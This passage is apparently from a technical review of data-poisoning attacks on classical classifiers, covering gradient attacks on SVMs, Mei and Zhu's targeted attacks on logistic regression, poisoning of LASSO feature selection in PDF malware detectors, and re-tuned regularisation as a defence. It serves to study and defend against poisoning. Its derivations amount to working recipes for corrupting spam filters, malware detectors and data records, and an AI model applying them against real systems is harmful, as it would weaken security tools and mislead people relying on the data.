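Biggio and colleagues explain in their 2014 chapter, but not in the 2012 paper, that they ran each single-point attack behind the 15% to 20% figure five times from different starting points and kept the best result. In a second experiment, they added several points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over random choices of training and validation images. The attack points had to make up at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error. The error grew steadily as the share of attack points rose to about 8%, but it varied a great deal from run to run, which the team attributed to the small data sets. The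 single-point figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Later surveys, including *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), have repeated it without this qualification.

The training sets were also very small. Each SVM was trained on 100 of the roughly 12,000 training images that MNIST has for each pair of digits. One poisoning point was therefore about 1% of the data, whereas it would have been less than 0.01% of the full set. A small sample of high-dimensional data also constrains the boundary very little in most directions, because there are far fewer margin support vectors than pixels.

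Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, repeated the attack with 400 training images and 1,000 validation images, on the digit pairs 4 against 0 and 9 against 8. Accuracy again fell steadily as the poisoning budget grew to 20% of the training set, so the effect does not depend on training sets of 100 images. They also tested a much simpler attack that involves no bilevel problem. It places mislabelled points where the other class is densest, each a weighted mixture of a few validation images. This attack lowered accuracy about as much as the gradient attack, and more when regularisation was weak. It generated 100 poisoning points in about 11 seconds, while the gradient attack took two to three minutes.

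The simple attack needs no access to the victim's training set, so this comparison makes linear SVMs look more vulnerable than the original experiments did. It also removes much of the practical reason for computing gradients against them. Cinà and colleagues show in a two-dimensional illustration that the simple attack can choose positions far from the best one for a single point. Many such points together still make the classes impossible to separate. Their results cover only linear classifiers, and they left non-linear ones to future work.

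### What the attacker has to know and control

The gradient formula uses the victim's training data, because the kernel values, the multipliers and the three groups all depend on it. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues still left attacks with surrogate data to future work. Demontis and colleagues later computed poisoning points against surrogate models and tried them on other classifiers, using 500 training images of the digits 8 and 9. The points often transferred, and they transferred best when the surrogate and the target were regularised to a similar degree. In some pairings they did more damage than points computed against the target, because a smoother surrogate can lead gradient ascent to a better maximum. Exact knowledge of the victim's model therefore seems to matter less than the derivation suggests.

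Control over labels is a harder requirement to meet. Every run starts with a false label, which the derivation takes as given. In a spam filter that learns from its users' decisions, an attacker can send any message but cannot decide how recipients will mark it. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation and say the poisoning point would have to meet further constraints to fool whoever assigns the labels. The changes to the digits might help a little, since a 7 that looks more like a 1 is more likely to be mistaken for one, but the team did not test whether people would give the altered images the labels the attack needs. Later researchers treated this restriction as a separate problem. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, uses "clean-label" for attacks in which the labels stay correct and the attacker makes only changes too slight to notice.

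The attacker also has to turn the final list of feature values back into a real object. For digits this is trivial, because the features are the pixels. A spam filter may count words, normalise the counts and apply other operations that are not smooth, and there may be no message that produces the values computed from the gradient. The 2014 chapter uses PDF files to study attacks on already trained classifiers. It is easy to insert objects into a PDF file but difficult to remove them without corrupting it, so an attacker can raise the feature values but not lower them.

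Such limits can be added to the attack as constraints on each step. For attacks on trained classifiers where features cannot be mapped directly back to objects, Biggio and colleagues suggest changing the real object at each step so that its features come as close as possible to the next point on the path. The 2012 paper lists this mapping problem as open for poisoning, and its experiments on digits avoid it.

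## Steering logistic regression to chosen weights (2015)

The gradient attack on SVMs raises the victim's loss without aiming for a particular classifier, but some attackers need one. A spammer may want a filter to ignore one word that indicates spam and otherwise work as before, so that nobody investigates. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed how to calculate such attacks. Their attacker picks a target, usually a vector of weights $w^*$, and looks for the smallest change to the training data that makes the victim learn it. In their attacks on classifiers, the attacker can alter the features of every existing example but cannot add examples or change labels.

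*Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), a follow-up by the same two researchers, describes another motive for poisoning, which is to mislead experts who interpret a linear model's weights to learn which factors matter. An attacker could do this by reversing the sign of a single weight, such as the one for whether a patient received a vaccine.

### Attacker risk and attacker effort

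Mei and Zhu describe the attacker's aims with two functions. The attacker risk $R_A(\hat\theta)$ measures how far the trained model falls short of what the attacker wants. The attacker effort $E_A(D, D_0)$ measures how much the attacker has changed the original training set $D_0$ to obtain the altered set $D$. The attacker minimises their sum:

$$\min_{D\in\mathcal{A}}\ R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta_D \in \arg\min_\theta O_L(D,\theta).$$

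$O_L$ is the learner's training objective, and $\mathcal{A}$ again contains the data sets within the attacker's capability. For both SVMs and logistic regression, Mei and Zhu use

$$R_A = \tfrac12\|\hat w - w^*\|^2, \qquad E_A = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|x_i - x_i^0\|^2,$$

where $x_i^0$ is the original position of example $i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of effort. It has nothing to do with the learner's regularisation weight, which this section writes as $\mu$.

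The framework also covers indiscriminate attacks, for which the attacker risk is the negative validation loss, and the effort is zero within the poisoning budget and infinite beyond it. Effort represents the chance of detection, on the reasoning that a heavily altered data set is more likely to attract attention.

### The attacker as a teacher

The "machine teaching" in the paper's title is the inverse of machine learning, in that it starts from a model and looks for data that will produce it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels numbers between 0 and 1 as positive if they exceed some threshold. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to locate the threshold to within 0.001, or about ten if it can choose which numbers to have labelled. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples,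 one just below it and one just above.

An attacker who poisons training data is like a teacher with bad intentions and an unsuspecting student. The teacher has to know how the student learns, so Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the learning algorithm, which they call a strong assumption.

An example from Zhu and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the learner's regularisation weight. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights, shrinks its slope towards zero. To teach a slope of 1 to a learner with regularisation weight 1, the teacher can present a single training point at $x = 1$ with the value 2, which is too high by the amount of the shrinkage. A learner with regularisation weight 2 would get a slope of 2/3 from the same point.

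### The implicit gradient of a convex learner

If the training objective is smooth and convex and the parameters are unconstrained, training ends exactly where the gradient of the objective is zero. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem with an equation:

$$\nabla_\theta O_L(D, \hat\theta) = 0.$$

Suppose the attacker changes a single number $d$ in the training data, say one feature of one example. The gradient at the old parameters is then no longer zero, and retraining moves the parameters until it is. Differentiating the equation with respect to $d$ gives

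$$H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial d} + \frac{\partial}{\partial d}\nabla_\theta O_L = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial d} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\nabla_\theta O_L.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. The last factor is the altered example's push on the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a movement. The same push moves the parameters much further where the objective is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

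When the learner's problem has constraints, Mei and Zhu take all the equations among its optimality conditions, including those for the multipliers, and differentiate them together in the same way. The linear system that Biggio and colleagues derived for the SVM has this form. The method requires the equations to be smooth and the matrix being inverted to have full rank. An SVM's equations are not smooth where a training point moves from one group to another.

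The attack then proceeds in small steps with retraining after each, as against the SVM, except that the attacker moves against the gradient of risk plus effort and can alter many examples at once. (The update formula printed in the paper adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would take the attacker away from the target.)

### Logistic regression in full

Write $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-y_i s_i})$ for the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of example $i$, where $s_i = w^\top x_i + b$ is its score. The training objective is

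$$O_L = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\big) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,y_i x_i = \mu w.$$

Each example pulls the weights in the direction $y_i x_i$ with strength $1-p_i$, and regularisation pulls them back towards zero. In a trained model, the combined pull of the examples balances the regularisation. Because $1-p_i$ is never exactly zero, every example affects the weights, so there are no reserve points to stall the attack.

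Differentiating once more with respect to $w$ gives the Hessian:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top + \mu I.$$

The paper prints $\lambda$ in the last term of $H$, but the correct constant is $\mu$, because $\lambda$ weights the attacker's effort and plays no part in training. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* derives the same matrix with the learner's regularisation weight. Implementing the attack from the printed formula gives wrong gradients, since $\lambda$ and $\mu$ can differ by orders of magnitude. With $\mu$ positive, $H$ is always invertible.

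Differentiating the balance condition with respect to the features of example $i$ instead gives its push on the weights, and so the implicit gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_i} = H^{-1}\Big[(1-p_i)\,y_i I - p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i w^\top\Big].$$

The two terms in the brackets often oppose each other. The first captures how moving the example changes the direction and length of $x_i$. The second captures how the move changes the example's score, and therefore the strength of its pull. If the attacker moves an example further into its own class, $p_i$ rises and the pull weakens.

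Spambase, the collection of emails in Mei and Zhu's main experiment, has 4,601 examples with 57 features each, so the full table of derivatives has 57 rows and 262,257 columns. The attacker does not need to write it out. It is enough to solve one system of 57 equations, $Hv = \hat w - w^*$. The gradient of the attacker's objective for example $i$ is then

$$(1-p_i)\,y_i\,v - p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^\top x_i)\,w + \lambda\,(x_i - x_i^0).$$

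Mei and Zhu's derivation omits the condition $\sum_i (1-p_i)y_i = 0$, which determines the learner's offset $b$. This amounts to assuming that the attack does not change $b$. To include the condition, the attacker adds a constant feature of 1 to every example and treats $b$ as its unpenalised weight, which adds a row and a column to the Hessian.

### A worked example with two points

In a small example with one feature, no offset and $\mu = 1$, there are two training points, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1. Both pull the weight upwards with the same strength, so the balance condition becomes $2/(1+e^w) = w$. The solution is $w \approx 0.675$, which gives each point's correct label a probability of about 0.663.

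For the positive point, the term in brackets is $0.337 - 0.224 \times 0.675 \approx 0.187$. The Hessian is $2 \times 0.224 + 1 \approx 1.447$, so the implicit gradient is $0.187/1.447 \approx 0.129$. Moving the point from 1 to 1.1 should therefore raise the weight by about 0.013, and retraining raises it by about 0.012.

The prediction gets worse as the point moves further:

| Position of the positive point | Weight predicted from the gradient at 1 | Weight after retraining |
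|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
| 1.5 | 0.739 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.715 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.681 |

The true weight peaks at about 0.717, when the point is near 1.78, and then falls. Beyond that position, the model assigns the point's label such a high probability that the remaining error shrinks faster than the feature value grows. A mislabelled point behaves differently, because the probability the model assigns to the false label does not rise as the point moves deeper into the other class.

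The peak reflects a general limit on this kind of attack. Multiplying the balance condition by $w$ gives $\mu\|w\|^2 = \sum_i t_i/(1+e^{t_i})$, where $t_i = y_i w^\top x_i$. Each term is at most about 0.2785, which it reaches at $t_i \approx 1.28$. With two points and $\mu = 1$, the weight therefore cannot exceed 0.746, wherever the attacker puts them.

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, used this constant to find the smallest training set that teaches a chosen nonzero weight vector to logistic regression without an offset. The set has $\mu\|w^*\|^2/0.2785$ examples, rounded up. To teach a weight of 1 with $\mu = 1$, the teacher needs four identical positive examples at about 0.81. An SVM needs $\mu\|w^*\|^2$ examples, also rounded up, so one is enough here. Ridge regression never needs more than one. These numbers apply to a teacher who chooses the whole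 training set. An attacker who starts with honest data also has to counteract its effect on the weights.

### Spam, wine and lake ice

Each feature in Spambase is the percentage of an email made up by a particular word or character. Mei and Zhu supposed that the attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps to identify spam. To obtain target weights, they set the percentage for "credit" to zero in every email and trained logistic regression on the altered data set. Since this data set produces the target weights by construction, they also used it as the baseline.

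The attack reduced the attacker risk to about zero with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for the baseline. It made the word "credit" less frequent in spam and more frequent in legitimate mail until the word no longer distinguished the two.

The second experiment used an SVM and 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties each, labelled as good or poor. The fictitious attacker wanted alcohol to seem the only property associated with quality. Mei and Zhu obtained the target weights by relabelling the wines according to whether their alcohol content was above average and training on those labels. Their baseline moved each wine to the nearest position where the target weights would classify it correctly and outside the margin. The attack reached the target with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for the baseline. Most of the change was in the alcohol values.

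These experiments show that following the gradient leads to the target weights, with 59% and 72% of the baselines' effort. However, the baselines are simple constructions, and Mei and Zhu tried only one target on each data set. They measured the distance between weight vectors but did not report how much spam then got past the filter. The attacker also had far more access than a spammer who sends a few messages. It could edit every example without any limit on the values, so the word "credit" could even make up a negative percentage of an email.

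The Spambase efforts do not fit the attacker's stated objective either. The learner's setting of $C = 0.01$ corresponds to $\mu = 100$. The trained weights cannot give a higher training objective than all-zero weights, which give $4601 \log 2 \approx 3189$, so no weight vector trained on this many emails can be longer than about 8. Two such vectors are at most 16 apart, so the attacker risk before the attack was at most 128. Leaving the data unchanged would therefore have given a lower attacker objective than an attack with an effort of 232. Mei and Zhu may have reported effort on a different scale, for example without the factor $\lambda/2$. If they did not, their solution does not minimise the stated objective.

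The third experiment fits a linear regression to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of −0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the recorded numbers of days so that the slope rises to zero.

The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the recorded values, and the weight on year $t$ is $(t-1950)/85{,}850$. The attacker needs changes $\delta_t$ whose weighted sum is 0.1. The best choice depends on how the attacker measures effort:

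- If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attacker should change each year in proportion to its weight. This adds $0.1\,(t-1950)$ days, which takes 5 days off 1900 and adds 5 to 2000. The whole record pivots around 1950.
- If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should put the entire change into a year with the largest weight. Mei and Zhu's solution alters only the last year. At a slope of −0.1, it has to add about 172 days.

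Both attacks produce a flat line. The single large change has a smaller absolute total, 172 days against 255, but about 34 times the sum of squares. Choosing an effort measure therefore means assuming what the victim would notice, which cannot be derived mathematically. Anyone who looked at the data would notice a winter with 172 extra days of ice, but they might miss changes of up to 5 days.

### Where "optimal" holds

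The lake attacks are optimal, as the paper's title claims. The attacker changes only the recorded outcomes, and the least-squares slope depends linearly on these, so the attack problem is convex and a single formula solves it exactly. Under the absolute measure, more than one attack is optimal, because the outcomes for 1900 and 2000 influence the slope equally strongly.

Mei and Zhu state that their attack problem for the SVM is convex, and refer to a longer technical report for the proof. The problem is convex if the multipliers $\alpha_i$ in $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ stay fixed, since the weights are then linear in the features. Mei and Zhu's gradient holds the multipliers fixed, so changing a feature of example $i$ changes the corresponding weight at a rate of $\alpha_i y_i$. This omits the response of the margin support vectors, which Biggio and colleagues had included three years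 earlier.

But retraining does change the multipliers. In the one-dimensional SVM example, with a mislabelled copy at a position $c$ between 1/3 and 10/3, this formula gives a derivative of −1, but the true derivative is 0. The same example also shows that the attacker's objective is not always convex. If the target weight is 0, the slope of the attacker risk drops from 0 to −2/3 as $c$ increases past 10/3. The effort term is smooth there, so the slope of the whole objective drops too, which cannot happen with a convex function. The SVM attack thus follows an approximate gradient on a problem that is not convex in general, although it did reach its target on the wine data.

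Mei and Zhu do not claim that the attacker's objective is convex for logistic regression, and the two-point example shows that it is not. In that example, placing the positive point at either about 1.25 or about 2.53 gives the target weight of 0.7. If the penalty for changing the data is small, both positions are close to local minima, and gradient descent ends in whichever is downhill from the starting point. Starting from the original data helps because the attacker prefers small changes, but it does not guarantee the best solution when thousands of examples move together. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation* notes that Mei and Zhu did not certify global optimality, which researchers have since found very hard to do even for small data sets.

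Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), credit Mei and Zhu with introducing the target model into poisoning, but object that Mei and Zhu's method gets stuck in bad local optima. Their own attacker adds new points instead of altering old ones. At each step, it finds the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, adds it to the training set and retrains the model. They prove that, for convex learners with suitable regularisation, the trained model approaches any attainable target as the number of added points grows.

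The gradient method also needs quantities that can change by small amounts, so it cannot handle label flips. Mei and Zhu dealt with them in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks* by changing the objective. The attacker picks flips that make the labels agree better with the target model, rather than working out what the victim would learn from the flipped labels. With the logistic loss, the gain from flipping label $i$ is $-y_i s^*(x_i)$, where $s^*$ is the target's score. The attacker therefore flips the labels of examples that the target misclassifies, starting with those that offer the largest gain relative to their cost.

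If each flip uses up part of a fixed budget, choosing which labels to flip is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. According to Mei and Zhu, a greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/\sqrt{e}$, or about 39%, of the best possible total gain. The guarantee covers agreement with the labels, not the retrained model, and they acknowledge that the victim may not reach the target. They compared the method only with random flips, although in 2012 Xiao and colleagues had published ALFA, which does account for retraining.

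### Robust learning and inspection

Mei and Zhu argue that existing "robust" learning methods, which prepare a classifier for altered inputs, are no defence against poisoning. These methods assume that the training data are clean and that an adversary may shift the test data by up to some distance. They then choose the model with the smallest worst-case error. If the training data are already poisoned, the methods protect against further changes to the poisoned data. The resulting model keeps the attacker's influence, and Mei and Zhu expect the added protection to make it needlessly blunt. They report no experiment to support this argument. It does not apply to methods that allow for corrupted training examples, such as the noise-tolerant learners that Kearns and Li studied.

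Mei and Zhu suggest that a defender calculate what an optimal attacker would change and ask human analysts to check those parts of the data first. In their examples, the analysts would look at extreme years in the lake record, legitimate emails in which "credit" appears surprisingly often, and good wines with very high alcohol values. Zhu and colleagues repeated the proposal three years later and added that defender and attacker could be modelled as players in a repeated game. *Machine Teaching*, the research page of Zhu's group, lists a related 2016 project that uses machine teaching to repair training data, changing it so that a model gets certain test items right.

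Mei and Zhu did not test inspection as a defence, and left defences to future work. To know where to look, a defender has to guess both the attacker's target and measure of effort. In the lake record, an analyst who checks for extreme years would find the one with 172 extra days of ice, but would find no such year if the attacker had minimised squared changes.

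## Attacking feature selection, and what regularisation changes (2015–2021)

In Mei and Zhu's wine experiment, the attacker wanted ten of eleven properties to look irrelevant. Designers of spam filters and malware detectors often use an algorithm to decide which features are relevant. They start with a feature for every word or keyword, and feature selection discards the uninformative ones, which makes the classifier faster to train and easier to interpret. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) studied an indiscriminate attack on linear classifiers that select features during training.

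### How a penalty discards features

The three methods they attacked differ only in their penalties. Each fits a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ to the labels +1 and −1 by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\lambda$ is now the learner's regularisation weight. Ridge regression uses the squared penalty $\Omega = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$. LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", uses the sum of the absolute weights, $\sum_k |w_k|$. The elastic net mixes the two, with a share $\rho$ for the absolute penalty and $1-\rho$ for the squared one.

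A poisoner can influence the weights more under the squared loss than under the hinge loss. Under the squared loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to its error times its feature values, so a mislabelled example has more influence the further its score is from the false label.

Only the absolute penalty can set a weight to exactly zero. The squared penalty pushes a weight towards zero with a force of $\lambda |w_k|$, which fades as the weight shrinks, while the absolute penalty pushes with a constant force of $\lambda$. If the data pull on a feature with a force below $\lambda$, its weight stays at zero and the classifier ignores the feature.

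The weights have simple formulas when the features are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Let $z$ be the average of the feature times the label. For positive $z$, the weight is $z/(1+\lambda)$ under ridge regression, $\max(z-\lambda, 0)$ under LASSO and $\max(z-\rho\lambda, 0)/(1+(1-\rho)\lambda)$ under the elastic net. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives:

| $z$ | Ridge | Elastic net | LASSO |
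|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

A designer who wants a fixed number of features can also rank them by absolute weight and keep the top $k$, which works for ridge regression too.

### The attacker's objective and its gradient

The attacker has $m$ clean examples, which are either the victim's training set or a surrogate, and adds a poisoning point $x_c$ with a preset label $y_c$. The attacker then maximises

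$$W = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \tfrac12\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

over the clean examples, where $w$ and $b$ come from training on those examples and $x_c$ together. This is the learner's own objective without the poisoning point. Training on the clean examples alone would minimise it, so the poisoning point can only raise it. The penalty term also rewards the attacker for large weights, whether or not they cause errors. No term in $W$ concerns which features survive, so any change in the selection is a by-product.

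By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c} = \frac1m\sum_{j}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\Big(x_j^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\Big)+\lambda\, r^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c},$$

where $r$ is the derivative of the penalty. The implicit gradient again comes from differentiating the optimality conditions, which gives a linear system:

$$\begin{bmatrix} S+\lambda V & \bar x\\ \bar x^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c\\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\frac1n\begin{bmatrix} x_c w^\top+(f(x_c)-y_c)\,I\\ w^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

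$S$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ and $\bar x$ is the average of $x_i$, both over the training set, including the poisoning point. $V$ is the second derivative of the penalty. It equals the identity matrix $I$ for ridge regression, $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net and zero for LASSO.

The absolute value has no derivative at zero, where its graph has a corner. Any slope between −1 and 1 is a valid "subgradient" there, so the attacker would seem to have many directions to explore whenever LASSO has discarded a feature. Xiao and colleagues avoid this search by using the fact that the penalty balances the pull of the data in a trained model. This leaves only one possible value:

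$$r = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

This determines $r$ but not how $r$ changes as the poisoning point moves. With $V = 0$, the linear system holds $r$ constant for every feature. This is correct for the features LASSO keeps, where $r$ stays at 1 or −1. For a discarded feature, a small move normally changes $r$ and leaves the weight at zero. An exact calculation would solve the system for the kept features only, so the published formula's gradient is approximate for LASSO and, for the same reason, the elastic net.

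Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, handled the corner in the absolute-value penalty differently. They bounded each weight between $-u_k$ and $u_k$, penalised the sum of the $u_k$ instead of the absolute weights, and enforced the bounds with a logarithmic barrier, which made the problem differentiable everywhere. The implicit gradient of this problem contains an extra term for each feature. As the barrier sharpens, this term vanishes for kept features and grows without limit for discarded ones, which holds their weights at zero.

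Xiao and colleagues' attacker moves several poisoning points one at a time, keeping the others in the training set. The attacker retrains the model at each step, starting from the previous solution, and cycles through the points until a full pass barely changes $W$. The attacker can therefore revise early points once later ones are in place, which is impossible if each point is fixed before the next is added. A line search sets the length of each step. The acceptance test printed in the paper requires $W$ to fall, so an attacker trying to raise $W$ has to reverse the inequality. When features can only take certain values, such as whole-number counts, the attacker tries changing the features with the largest gradient entries, one at a time, and keeps the change that raises $W$ most.

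### Malware in PDF files

PDF files are convenient carriers for malware because they can contain scripts and executable code. Keywords in a file indicate what kinds of content it holds, and a detector can use the count of each keyword as a feature.

Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones, and took 114 keywords from the 1,000 earliest files. From the rest, they drew five training sets of 300 files, each paired with a test set of 5,000, and five surrogate sets of 300 for an attacker with limited knowledge. They capped each keyword count at 20 to limit the attacker, then divided it by 20 so that every feature ranged from 0 to 1. They set $\rho$ to 0.5, tuned $\lambda$ for each method and added up to 75 poisoning points, or 20% of the enlarged training set.

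At 20% poisoning, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels did much less damage. Attackers with surrogate data did about as well as those who knew the victim's training set, so keeping the training data secret would have offered little protection.

The cap on keyword counts still leaves the attacker a lot of influence over the weights. Suppose a keyword occurs once in each of 60 malicious files and never in a harmless one. Each of these files has a feature value of 0.05, so at the start of training, when all weights are zero, they together push the keyword's weight up with a force of 3. A poisoning file with 20 occurrences and the label "harmless" pushes it down with a force of 1, so three such files, about 1% of the training set, cancel the effect of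 the 60 malicious files.

The attacker also needs the poisoning files to receive false labels. If anti-virus software labels the training files, the attacker has to craft files that the software will mislabel in the way the attack requires. PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDFs, instead learns from users who check some of its decisions.

### How stable the selected features were

To measure the effect on feature selection, Xiao and colleagues used an index that the computer scientist Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007. If two sets of $k$ features, chosen from $d$, have $q$ features in common, the index is

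$$I = \frac{qd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

The index equals 1 for identical sets and is about 0 for sets that overlap as much as random ones. Two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 have about 8 in common on average. If two sets of this size shared 19, their index would be about 0.5.

Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features selected with and without poisoning, and did the same for the top 50. The index fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. Adding at most 15 poisoned files to the 300 clean ones (less than 5% of the training set) made the features selected by LASSO almost random by this measure.

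They conclude that an attacker can completely control which features the algorithm selects, but the index shows only that the attacker can disrupt the selection, which is easier than dictating it. They describe but did not test an attack that forces the selection of particular features so that malware can later evade the classifier more easily. Li and colleagues designed an attack that enlarges or suppresses chosen weights and changes the others as little as possible. However, their attacker edits the existing data and can see all of it.

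A low index does not necessarily mean a bad classifier either. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, poisoning that lowers $z$ from 0.52 to 0.48 makes LASSO discard the feature, but its weight was only 0.02. The ridge weight changes more, from 0.35 to 0.32, but the feature's rank may stay the same. When two keywords usually occur together, LASSO may also switch from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. In the malware experiment, the selection was almost random at 5% poisoning, but the error reached 20% only at 20% poisoning.

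Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression held up better because it spreads the weights more evenly over more features, so each training point has less effect on the selection. LASSO's reputation for robustness concerns random disturbances. Keeping only a few features makes the result less sensitive to noise but introduces some systematic error, or bias. Poisoning points are all chosen to serve the same goal, so they add to this bias.

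The linear system points to another reason. Where the training data vary little along a direction, $S$ has a small eigenvalue $s$. The same push moves the weights in proportion to $1/s$ under LASSO (among the features it keeps), $1/(s+(1-\rho)\lambda)$ under the elastic net and $1/(s+\lambda)$ under ridge regression. With $s = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, these factors are 1,000, about 20 and about 10. The squared penalty thus limits how far a poisoning point can move the weights. Still, the three methods differed only slightly in classification error, so none of them was safe.

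### Choosing the regularisation weight again under attack

A larger $\lambda$ lowers that limit further, so the result of an attack depends on who sets $\lambda$ and when. Xiao and colleagues kept $\lambda$ constant as the share of poisoning points grew. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) objected in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* that keeping it constant makes regularisation look weaker than it is, because a defender would tune $\lambda$ on the data at hand.

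Their defender trains on the poisoned data but has a small set of trusted examples, $D_{\text{val}}$, and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest loss on it. The attacker knows the trusted examples and tries to raise the same loss:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p\in\mathcal{A}}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}}\ell\big(y,\,s_{\hat\theta}(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta\in\arg\min_\theta O_L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\lambda,\theta),$$

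where $O_L$ is the training objective. In each round, the algorithm retrains the model, moves the poisoning points up the gradient of the validation loss and moves $\lambda$ down it. The gradient for $\lambda$ also follows from the optimality conditions: with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, the trained weights change at a rate of $-H^{-1}w$ as $\lambda$ grows. In practice, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues estimated both gradients by working backwards through a limited number of training steps.

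The order of the minimum and the maximum means that the defender commits to a $\lambda$ first and the attacker responds to it. A defender who tunes $\lambda$ after the poisoning points are in place can do at least as well on the trusted examples, so an exact solution would not overstate how well the defence works. But the algorithm takes only local steps, and if it misses the strongest attack, regularisation will look better than it is.

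A small example illustrates the idea with two classes of 16 points each and one mislabelled point. Without regularisation, the point tilts the boundary of a logistic regression classifier considerably, but with a regularisation strength of $\lambda = 20$ the boundary barely moves. The $\lambda$ that performs best on the validation set is also largest when the point is placed where it could otherwise do the most damage.

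The main experiments used logistic regression with the squared penalty on three tasks: telling the handwritten digits 0 and 8 apart, T-shirts and pullovers, and dogs and fish. (For the animals, the features were 2,048 values computed by an existing neural network.) Each task had 512 training examples and 171 trusted ones. The attacker controlled up to 85 training examples, or 16.6%, and the results are averages over ten random splits. The team compared four ways of setting $\lambda$:

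| Choice of $\lambda$ | Test error without poisoning | Test error as poisoning grows |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | low | rises significantly |
| Tuned once, on clean data | low | rises significantly |
| Very large | significantly higher | rises only slightly |
| Tuned again under attack | as low as with clean tuning | rises much less, then levels off |

The re-tuned $\lambda$ rose with the number of poisoning points on all three tasks. On clean data, the team had searched values of $\lambda$ only up to about 2.7, since larger ones brought no improvement. Under attack, they let $\lambda$ reach 200 for the digits, 400 for the clothes and 20,000 for the animals. A value tuned on clean data may therefore be far too small for poisoned data.

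This supports the objection to a fixed $\lambda$, but it does not show how much re-tuning would have helped the malware detectors, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used a different loss and different data from the PDF experiment. They tested the absolute penalty in a later, longer study, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), which used 5,000 training examples per task and up to 35% poisoning. With re-tuning, both penalties reduced the damage by similar amounts. The consistency index still fell as poisoning grew, but less with regularisation. Re-tuning helped neural networks with two hidden layers even more.

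### What stronger regularisation costs and requires

A very large $\lambda$ makes the classifier underfit, leaving it too constrained to learn the real difference between the classes. Re-tuning $\lambda$ avoids this underfitting when the data are clean. But under heavy poisoning, the re-tuned classifier performs about as well as the one with a very large $\lambda$, so the attacker can still cause some loss of accuracy. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for backdoor attacks on image classifiers, where stronger regularisation made the attacks less successful but always lowered test performance.

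Regularisation may also interfere with other defences. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention earlier results on linear SVMs which suggest that a larger $\lambda$ can make outlier detectors less effective. In the doctoral thesis *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, Carnerero Cano (2024) extended the work to regression models and found that state-of-the-art defences failed against attacks designed to be hard to detect.

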